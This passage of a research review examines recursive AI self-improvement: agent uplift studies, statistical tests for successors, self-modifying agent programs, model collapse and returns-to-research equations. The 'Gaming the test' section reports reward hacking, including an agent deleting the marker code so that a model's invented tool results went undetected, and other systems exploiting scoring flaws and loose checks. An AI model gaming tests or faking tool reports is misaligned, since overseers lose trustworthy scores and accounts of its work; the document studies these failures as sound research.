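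The agents' judgement was much weaker. They began with ideas similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Neither used even half of its budget for running the model. The agents had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments.

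Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Their sample is still very small. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers have published the reviews and some of the agents' work so that others can judge.

Agents given whole questions like these would have been below the usefulness threshold, since the laboratory would have spent days reviewing papers it couldn't use. They could be well above it if a researcher chose the experiments and gave them only the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving an already chosen metric. If it depends mostly on the second, this test understates how much the agents could contribute.

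### More code than people can review

Checking can also take more work as people use AI more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, or bundles of changes submitted for review, that each engineer got into its code. It did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

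Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes in other developers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and rose further as they used it more. Developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits the slowdown Becker and colleagues found on mature projects.

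The number of pull requests tripled, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. They left written comments, a sign that somebody had looked closely, on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

The effect on quality is uncertain. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they didn't have to fix bugs unusually often after merging AI-written code. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures could miss security flaws, or code that becomes harder to change over several years.

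In the break-even calculation, a backlog of reviews raises c. The company kept c down by having people check less, but the true value of c is higher than it appears if the automated reviewers are poor. An AI laboratory would face the same choice if its models wrote code faster than its researchers could read it. The company's figures don't show whether that laboratory would get better models, because the company's developers were writing business software.

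### Common errors in claims of uplift

People often rely on workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, even though the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether it had helped them at all. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had improved their work. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but the median answers about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

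Researchers can accurately report a speedup from AI that is much larger than the increase in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI can't help with, and uses AI in the other ten to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a threefold speedup. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much as 20 hours of ordinary work, the week has produced 50 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a gain of 25%.

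Counting code is unreliable for similar reasons. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work, but took longer to finish. A large rise in code can still be evidence of some uplift. Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR that Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code implies, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Even on this favourable reading, research output rose much less than the amount of code.

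The choice of tasks can make AI seem more or less helpful than it is. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub's Copilot took 56% less time. Becker and colleagues object that the task was unlike most software work and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs. Their own trial may have understated the benefit of AI, since it tested developers on code they knew extremely well. For a claim about a chain of machines, the fairest sample would come from a laboratory's own list of planned work, including the choice of experiments, with the tasks fixed before anyone knows which ones will allow AI.

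## Checking that each successor is better

Even when people and AI systems work faster together, the successor they build may be no better than its predecessor, so a chain needs a test for choosing which successors take over. Suppose half of all proposed changes improve a system by one point and the other half worsen it by one point. With a perfect test, every accepted change adds a point. If the test passes 60% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones, an accepted change adds only 0.2 points on average. If it passes every change, the average gain is zero.

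### The number of games needed

Luck can easily hide a small gain. If two equally good players play 100 games with no draws, the newer one will win 55 or more about 18% of the time. The typical error in a measured win rate is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of games, or 5 points after 100 games and half a point after 10,000.

Suppose a developer wants to pass a player with a real lead 80% of the time, and to pass an equal player only 5% of the time. The match then needs roughly

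1.55 / d²

games, where d is the lead over 50%, written as a fraction.

| True win rate of the successor | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 155 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51% | 15,500 |
| 50.1% | 1,550,000 |

A player that wins 51% of its games has a fifth of the lead of one that wins 55%, so its lead takes 25 times as many games to detect. This is a particular problem for a chain of slightly smarter machines, because dividing the same progress into smaller steps means each step needs much more testing.

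Developers can reduce the number of games needed by testing less often. If each new version beats the previous one 51% of the time, the fifth beats the original about 55% of the time. Testing all five steps separately takes about 77,500 games in total, while a single test after the fifth step takes 620. However, a single test can miss a harmful change if the other four are good.

Trying more candidates means more will pass by chance. If 100 candidates are all as good as the current system, about five will pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. Testing those five again, as METR did with the agents' claims in its speedrun study, would usually remove them all.

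### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is a good example of a chain that worked. It combined a neural network with a program that used the network to search ahead through possible moves. The network started from random play, with no human games to learn from. The best version so far played against itself, and DeepMind's software trained a new version on those games. The new version then played 400 games against the best one and took its place only if it won 55% of them.

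An equal player would pass this test about one time in 40. A player with a true win rate of 51% would pass about one time in 16, one with 55% about half the time, and one with 60% 98% of the time. So the test would have rejected most slightly better players. But a rejected version continued training, so small gains could build up until one version was far enough ahead to pass.

The exact rules of Go helped in several ways. A computer could determine the winner without human judgement, so it was practical to play millions of games. The opponent improved along with the chain, so scores didn't get stuck near 100% as they do on a fixed test. The test also measured the skill that produced the next generation, because stronger players produced better games to learn from. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, dropped the 400-game test and updated a single network continuously, yet still became superhuman,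 so the chain could do without a formal test when every game had a reliable result.

The gains did level off. After about three days, AlphaGo Zero passed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 21 it matched a stronger version, AlphaGo Master. It gained roughly 1,100 Elo points in those 18 days, but only about 330 in the last 19 days of the run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that people, not the players, wrote the learning algorithm, and that it stayed the same throughout.

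### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Other researchers have let AI systems change part of their own design. Usually the language model stays the same and rewrites its scaffold, the program that decides what to send the model and what to do with its replies. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short scaffold called an improver, which takes a piece of code, prompts a model for better versions, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code.

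"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)" tested whether a language model could improve an "improver", a program that uses the model to improve other code. The main task was to work out which digits in a string determine its label, given examples with some wrong labels. The experiment used an automatic score on 20 problems to choose which improver to keep, and 50 new problems to check whether it was really better. Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, average scores on the new problems rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more.

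GPT-3.5 started ahead, with 65% against GPT-4's 61%. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. One kind of change replaced random strings in a program, which did little harm to short solutions to the task but damaged the improver's much longer code. So a model can be good enough to solve a problem and still be too weak to improve the tool that solves it. This is fairly direct evidence of a usefulness threshold for one job, though it comes from one main task and three models.

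Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five new tasks without changing it further. It beat the original improver on all of them. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. The loop ran for a fixed number of rounds, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains would have ended.

Yampolskiy gives an example of how such a loop might stop producing improvements. A program that makes other programs faster could be run on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds there would be nothing left to change.

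### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a system built on a language model, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The program starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, an agent reads the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The program then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and, if the agent can still edit code, adds it to an archive. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of a later one, although agents with high scores and few children have a better chance.

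On SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed.

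Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the designer never improves, but the agents it designs still reach 39.0% on SWE-bench. So 19 points of the 30-point gain didn't require recursion. The other 11 points are the evidence that better agents were also better designers. Three runs of the full program on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not due to chance.

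The Polyglot result also shows how selection inflates a score. The 38.0% score comes from the 50 tasks the program used to choose among agents. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

The improvements sometimes carried over to other models. The SWE-bench scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the Polyglot scaffold raised the scores of two Claude models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points, too little to rule out luck.

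One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a lot of money, and it stopped because it reached its limit of 80 rounds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

### Its successors

Several later programs have higher reported scores. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform rather than by its own score. This is sensible because an agent that solves tasks well may not design good successors. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents compare their failures across several tasks, or study how an agent from another branch handled the same task. Their best scaffold raised a fixed Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

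*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports scores of 56.7% for the Huxley program and 78.3% for the Mendel program on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks. The two programs used different language models, so their scores are not steps in one chain. With only 60 tasks, each score also has a typical error of five or six percentage points.

*Hyperagents* addressed a different weakness of the Darwin program, which uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what an agent should change next. The new version lets agents rewrite that procedure too. Over five runs of 80 rounds, its coding scores were about as good as the Darwin program's. In 100-round runs on subjects other than coding, it did much better than the original Darwin program, but its lead over a version that people had adapted for each subject could have been luck.

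Its most useful experiment measured design ability directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave each designer the same weak agent and 50 attempts to improve it at a new subject, marking mathematics olympiad solutions. The original designers typically made no progress, and designers from the Darwin program made little or none. Designers that had already improved themselves on other subjects made substantial gains. Some of the gain came from fixing the format of the agent's answers, which had initially kept its score at zero. The researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

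*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a program from the company Weco AI. One agent rewrites the code of a second, which does AI research tasks. The second agent sees public scores while it works but is graded on hidden data. Over eight days, the first agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them set a new best grade. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs found only two and four improvements.

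The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks. But an earlier version, from the 47th rewrite, beat the final agent on two of them. Yampolskiy had warned that a gain in one area can hide a loss in another, which makes it hard to say that a general-purpose successor is better overall.

The staff's agent did all the rewriting in the main run, so that run was also not quite a chain. When Srikanth and colleagues gave the job to one of the improved agents, it found improvements too. They couldn't tell whether it was a better designer than the staff's agent, because the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much. Testing a successor as a designer is much harder than testing it on tasks, since each measurement requires a whole run of designing and grading.

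### Stricter rules for accepting changes

The simplest rule is to accept any change that raises the test score. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that 45.59% of the updates accepted under this rule made the system worse. One cause is luck, and another is that each new proposal draws on results from earlier rounds, so the chain gradually adapts to the particular questions in the test. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) explains that ordinary validation works for candidates that are fixed in advance and limited in complexity, and a self-improving system may meet neither condition.

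Gao and colleagues treat each test as a bet that the candidate is good enough. The stake starts at 1, grows when the candidate beats the current system on a question, and shrinks when the candidate does worse. If the candidate is not good enough, the bet has no expected profit, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Their program accepts a candidate once its stake passes a threshold of this kind. It also divides a fixed allowance for errors among all the rounds and requires more evidence from questions it has used before.

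On two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark, this method cut the share of accepted updates that were harmful to 2.78%. Its average gain, about 25 percentage points, was still the highest of the methods compared. The guarantee depends on a good estimate of how much reusing questions inflates the scores. It also allows small losses, because requiring proof of improvement would reject too many good candidates. If each update can lose up to one point, 20 updates could lose 20 points in total.

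*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off between harmful updates, missed improvements and the effort of checking. A rule that rejected every agent scoring below its parent would also have ended the best line of agents in the Darwin program, which included two such agents. Researchers can avoid this by keeping weaker agents in an archive for further experiments, while using a strict test to decide which agent to release.

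### AlphaEvolve

Small gains are much easier to confirm when the measurement is precise. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to programs, then scores the changes with automatic tests. It found a better way to divide up a large calculation in the software that trains Gemini, which made the calculation run 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

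This 1% gain is as small as a 51% player's lead, but it takes far fewer than 15,500 trials to detect, because a measured time gives far more information than a win or loss in Go. If the time for one training step typically varies by 2%, then after 400 steps with each version of the software, the error in the comparison is about 0.14%, so a 1% gain is easy to see.

AlphaEvolve is an example of a model helping to produce its successor, with a known gain. But halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1%, each found in software that the earlier ones had already made faster. Faster training also doesn't make the new Gemini better at finding the next reduction, unless Google uses the saved computing time to train a stronger model.

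Later results came largely from mathematics. In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner reported on 67 problems they had given AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. It also exploited loose checks. For example, if the checking program tested a condition only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could find an answer that satisfied the condition at those points but violated it elsewhere.

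### Gaming the test

Exploiting a flaw in a test is called reward hacking. Better statistics don't prevent it, because the resulting score can be large and perfectly repeatable, and so pass even the strictest check that it isn't due to chance.

In one of STOP's tasks, the code that calculated accuracy was written for answers in a certain layout. A rewritten program returned them in a different layout and scored over 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues also found that when they didn't enforce limits on calls to the model, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the loop selected them.

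Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a more serious case when they used the Darwin program to fix a fault in Claude, which sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had never used. They put special markers in the records of real tool use, and lowered an agent's score if the markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by deleting the code that wrote the markers, which left the fault in place but stopped the test from detecting it.

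Gaming is worse in a chain than in a single test because later generations inherit it. Once an agent has a false perfect score, no real improvement can score higher, so a program that always builds on the highest scorer would stop improving.

Hiding the test from agents helps prevent them from gaming it. The Darwin program gamed its score more often when agents could see the checking code. AIDE² bases its grades on data that the agent under test never sees, and its rate of reward hacking on a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the staff's agent. Srikanth and colleagues had not selected for less reward hacking, so the rate might rise in another run. People can also read each change before accepting it, though human review takes time that the chain was supposed to save.

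### Model collapse

A chain can also get worse because of its training data. Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety when developers train each generation of models on the output of earlier ones. Rare words, facts and styles tend to disappear first. If a test covers mostly common things, the models' scores could hold steady or even rise while this happens.

A simple example shows the effect. The first model estimates the average and the variance, a measure of spread, of 100 numbers from real data. Each later model learns only from 100 new numbers generated by the model before it. With the standard maximum-likelihood formula, the variance falls by 1% per generation on average, because a small sample tends to miss the extremes. On average, 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500.

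If each generation instead keeps all the earlier numbers, including the real ones, and adds 100 new ones, the average loss at generation t is only 1% divided by t². These losses add up to less than 2%, so about 98% of the variance remains however long the chain runs. In this example, developers avoid collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result, finding that even a tiny share of generated data can cause collapse. However, they use "collapse" for a milder problem, in which adding more data stops improving the model. So keeping the real data may prevent a chain from getting much worse without ensuring that it gets better.

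To get better, a chain needs information from outside the model. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. About 98% of the answers that pass are correct, so the next model learns from better answers than the first one usually gives. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games without collapsing, because the rules of Go determined the correct result of every game. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that without such feedback, language models often get worse when they revise their own reasoning.

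A checker can keep a model's answers accurate without keeping them varied. If a model usually solves the easy problems but almost never the hard ones, nearly all the answers that pass will be to easy problems. The next model, trained on those answers, may score higher on its first attempt but lose the ability to solve a hard problem even once in 100 attempts. A developer who records the success rates for both one attempt and 100 attempts in every generation can catch this early and add more hard problems before the ability disappears.

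## Calculating whether gains pay for further gains

Progress can become very slow even if every successor in the chain improves on its predecessor, because each improvement may take more research than the last. But a better AI system can also do more research. Economists have an equation that compares these two effects and reduces the return threshold to a single number that people can try to estimate.

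### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise a country's productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

For AI software, A is efficiency. If a better training recipe halves the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, A doubles. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponents have these meanings:

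- λ (lambda) describes how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

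With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whenever β is above zero. If β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies have found this kind of slowdown in software and AI algorithms, as well as in farming and semiconductors. Something else therefore has to increase research effort to keep progress from slowing.

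### When AI supplies the researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. The return threshold then follows in a few steps:

1. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is C × A.
2. Putting C × A in place of I gives a growth rate of θ × C^λ × A^λ / A^β.
3. Since θ and C are fixed, the growth rate is a constant times A^(λ − β).
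4. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is steady. If λ is smaller, growth slows.

This comparison is usually written as a ratio, r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. Progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

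*Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong, reached the same condition without Jones's equation. It describes sorting all possible improvements from best to worst value for effort, then dividing them into tiers that each double the quality of the software. A system that is twice as good does twice as much work in the same time. So the doubling time stays constant if each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, and shrinks if it takes less.

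Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity. He writes the amount of progress per year, rather than the percentage, as a constant times A^(1 + λ − β), and calls that exponent r. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 2, but Ord's r is 1.5. Both numbers cross 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere. For example, an r of 0 in Ord's paper means that efficiency grows by the same amount every year, while returns to research of 0 would mean that extra researchers make no difference.

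The threshold of 1 also depends on step 1's assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues treat the size of this effect as a separate quantity to measure. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only 41%, r would have to exceed 2 before progress accelerated. Research effort could rise by less than efficiency if people still did some of the research, or if the fixed stock of chips limited the number of experiments, which the next section covers.

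### Three chains with different returns

When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows three chains in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| Second doubling | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Third doubling | 22 months | 12 months | 8 months |
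| Tenth doubling | 174 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 53 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

In the first chain, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last, but only twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes about 1.35 times as long. In the third, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research each doubling needs. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024 in all three chains.

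The chain with r = 0.7 slows down but never stops, because the equation has no ceiling. Ord points out that this is a by-product of the equation's simple form. Real diminishing returns could stop progress completely.

The value of λ affects how quickly the chains diverge. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.4, the second doubling takes 10.9 months instead of 9.8. The equation also doesn't determine how long the first doubling takes, so a chain with r above 1 could start very slowly and still accelerate.

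"Why AI may not foom" gives a hypothetical example of such a start, in which AI research begins in 2000 and produces a machine as capable as the whole research community in 2080. In its first year, that machine adds one year of progress to the existing 80, so it would take about 58 years to double its own quality. But this result depends on measuring quality in years of past research. Ho and colleagues, whose estimate Cunningham and colleagues use, found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by two thirds every year. By this measure, efficiency doubled about every eight months while people were doing the research.

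### Generation time

In the chain with r = 1.4, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 67 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He also objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up research. In practice, a gain helps only after developers have built it into a system and put that system to work.

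Suppose the chain follows the same rule, but its gains take effect only once every four months. After five years, it reaches about 100 times its starting efficiency, compared with about 3,000 times for the continuous version. After 68 months, by which time the continuous version has become infinite, it reaches about 360 times. Its growth is still accelerating, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite number of steps.

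Ord therefore distinguishes doubling time from generation time. A generation that lasts four months and doubles efficiency has a doubling time of four months, and so does one that lasts eight months and quadruples efficiency. But if generations always last eight months, growth can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gains. Ord proves that this can happen only if the gains add up to more than any limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. If both conditions hold, even small and shrinking gains are enough.

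Generation times could shrink, at least for a while. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, notes that better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, and suggests further improvements could keep shortening them. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

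A much older model leaves out the growing difficulty of research. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined AIs that worked on making computers faster and ran on those same computers. If the first doubling in speed took two years, the next would take one year and the third six months, and the speed would become infinite after four years. In Jones's equation, this is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find. But Ord points out that chip makers have needed more and more researchers to keep up their rate of progress.

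### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, described earlier, involves the same kind of threshold. He is right that a small change in the pile's multiplication factor, k, can completely change the reaction's outcome, and the same is true of r. But a pile completes each round in a fraction of a second, so the comparison is misleading about how soon the difference would appear in a chain of machines.

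The comparison to a nuclear chain reaction is also misleading below the threshold, because a better training recipe remains available to every later generation, while neutrons disappear. The chain with r = 0.7 is below the return threshold, but it still becomes 32 times as efficient in ten years. "Why AI may not foom" similarly argues that a mind that runs out of quick insights can usually fall back on a slower search, so its progress need not stop.

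A small change in r near the threshold may have little effect on a chain for a long time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes 12.8 months with r at 0.99 and 11.3 months with r at 1.01. Given ordinary measurement errors, an observer with ten years of data couldn't tell the two chains apart. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to "peter out rapidly" or to take off, but these chains would do neither for many years.

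Nobody holds r steady the way an engineer can hold k steady with control rods. It could fall as researchers use up the easy ideas, or rise after a discovery opens up new ones. So even if r is 1.4 this year, it may not stay there long enough for the tenth doubling to take two months.

### Burtsev's ratio

Burtsev allows for such changes by calculating the balance at each point along the way. For a single AI developer, his ratio is

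R = (χ × a) / σ

where a is how much a small gain in ability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives the development process, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which the same gain makes further progress harder. Gains compound when R is above 1.

Burtsev's starting values provide an example. He assumes that current methods have a ceiling, and measures ability as a fraction of the distance from the present level to that ceiling. Suppose ability rises by 1% of that distance, which could make research 3% more productive. If only half of this benefit remains after testing, training and release, productivity rises by only 1.5%. The same gain in ability also makes further progress 2% slower, so R is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

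Now suppose the company gets better at testing AI-written changes and adding them to its next model, so that 80% of the benefit survives. The increase becomes 2.4% and R becomes 1.2, so the company has crossed the return threshold with the same model. This is why Burtsev says the crossing need not happen at any particular level of ability. A very capable system could also stay below the threshold if its ideas rarely reached the next model, or if easy improvements had become scarce.

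When AI does all the research in Jones's equation, R equals λ/β. A 1% gain in efficiency speeds up progress by about λ% because it adds research effort, and slows it by about β% because further gains become harder to find. Burtsev's ratio therefore gives the same test as r > 1, but also covers cases where some of the benefit is lost.

Burtsev also simulated several chains that start from the same ability but have different values of a. In each, χ starts at one half and rises as the systems become more capable. As in his simulations of several laboratories, AGI is halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence is 80% of the way.

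| Strength of feedback (a) | R at the start | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 0.5, R never comes near 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. When a is 3, R passes 1 about 11% of the way to the ceiling, peaks at roughly 1.06 and falls below 1 again at about 30%, well before AGI. The chain still reaches AGI 11 years earlier than it would without feedback. The values are only illustrative, as in his other simulations.

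The crossing may also go unnoticed when it happens, because growth just past it can be slow. If R is 1.1 and a gain takes six months to start helping with further research, his formulas imply that an extra gain in ability takes about 87 years to double, using the starting speed and difficulty from his simulations. If research goes ten times as fast, doubling takes about 12 years. More staff and compute can't bring this below about 3.6 years unless the delay also gets shorter.

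Someone looking at a graph of test scores could therefore miss the crossing, or mistake a rise in spending for one. Burtsev recommends measuring the feedback and the growing difficulty separately over several generations.

### Estimating r from past research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time. Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if the extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which requires the ratio of the two growth rates to be λ/β.

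Erdil and colleagues apply this to the productivity of the US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues, who collected the data, had estimated 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from a more careful statistical model. All three estimates are far below 1. In a chain of machines with r at 0.25 and λ at 1, each doubling would take eight times as long as the last.

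But productivity and research effort rose together so closely over this long record that its 66 yearly observations are worth only about three independent ones for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues also couldn't rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that the growth in research had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r is fairly precise only if we already assume that more research raises productivity.

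Choosing what to count as research effort is another difficulty. For a chess program, we could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everybody who studies game-playing software. Suppose efficiency doubles every year while the small group triples and the large group grows by half. Using the small group gives an r of 0.63, which is below the threshold, and using the large one gives 1.7, which is above it. Narrow groups tend to grow faster because they start smaller, so using them tends to give a lower r.

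Efficiency is also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues estimate the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish from its playing strength, counting a rise of about 99 Elo points as one doubling. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks, so a statistical method that assumes smooth progress would give misleading results. In AI more generally, an improvement may save much more compute in a large system than in a small one, or help on one narrow test but not on others.

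Many areas of software also have few measurements. The equation has three unknown quantities, so finding them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and more to allow for random variation. Where data are scarce, Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible values and adjust it to fit the evidence. These methods show how uncertain the estimate is, but with only a few measurements the estimate still depends partly on the starting range.

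### Estimates for AI

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r for AI is roughly 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. The efficiency figure comes from Ho and colleagues' study of language models. The effort figure is a rounded combination of staff numbers at leading companies, which grew two- or threefold a year, and compute, which grew about 3.3-fold a year.

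An estimate exactly on the threshold can't show which side AI is on. Cunningham and colleagues also list other published estimates of efficiency growth, and the simple method gives very different values of r for each of them:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles every year | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (training on a small scale) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
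| 2.5 times (training at the largest scale) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages, a higher estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last at the lowest value in the table, and about 60% as long at the highest. The simple method also assumes steady growth, which no longer holds for companies whose use of AI agents for research has risen sharply in 2026.

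Other researchers have fitted Jones's equation to AI and reached more optimistic conclusions about r. Eth and Davidson focus on the returns to software research and conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models how much faster progress might become. But both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent evidence that r is above 1.

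*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is more cautious. It finds that, by earlier estimates, r has a substantial chance of being above 1 in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. However, it argues that the data are weak and that the models leave out important features of AI research, so it considers the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

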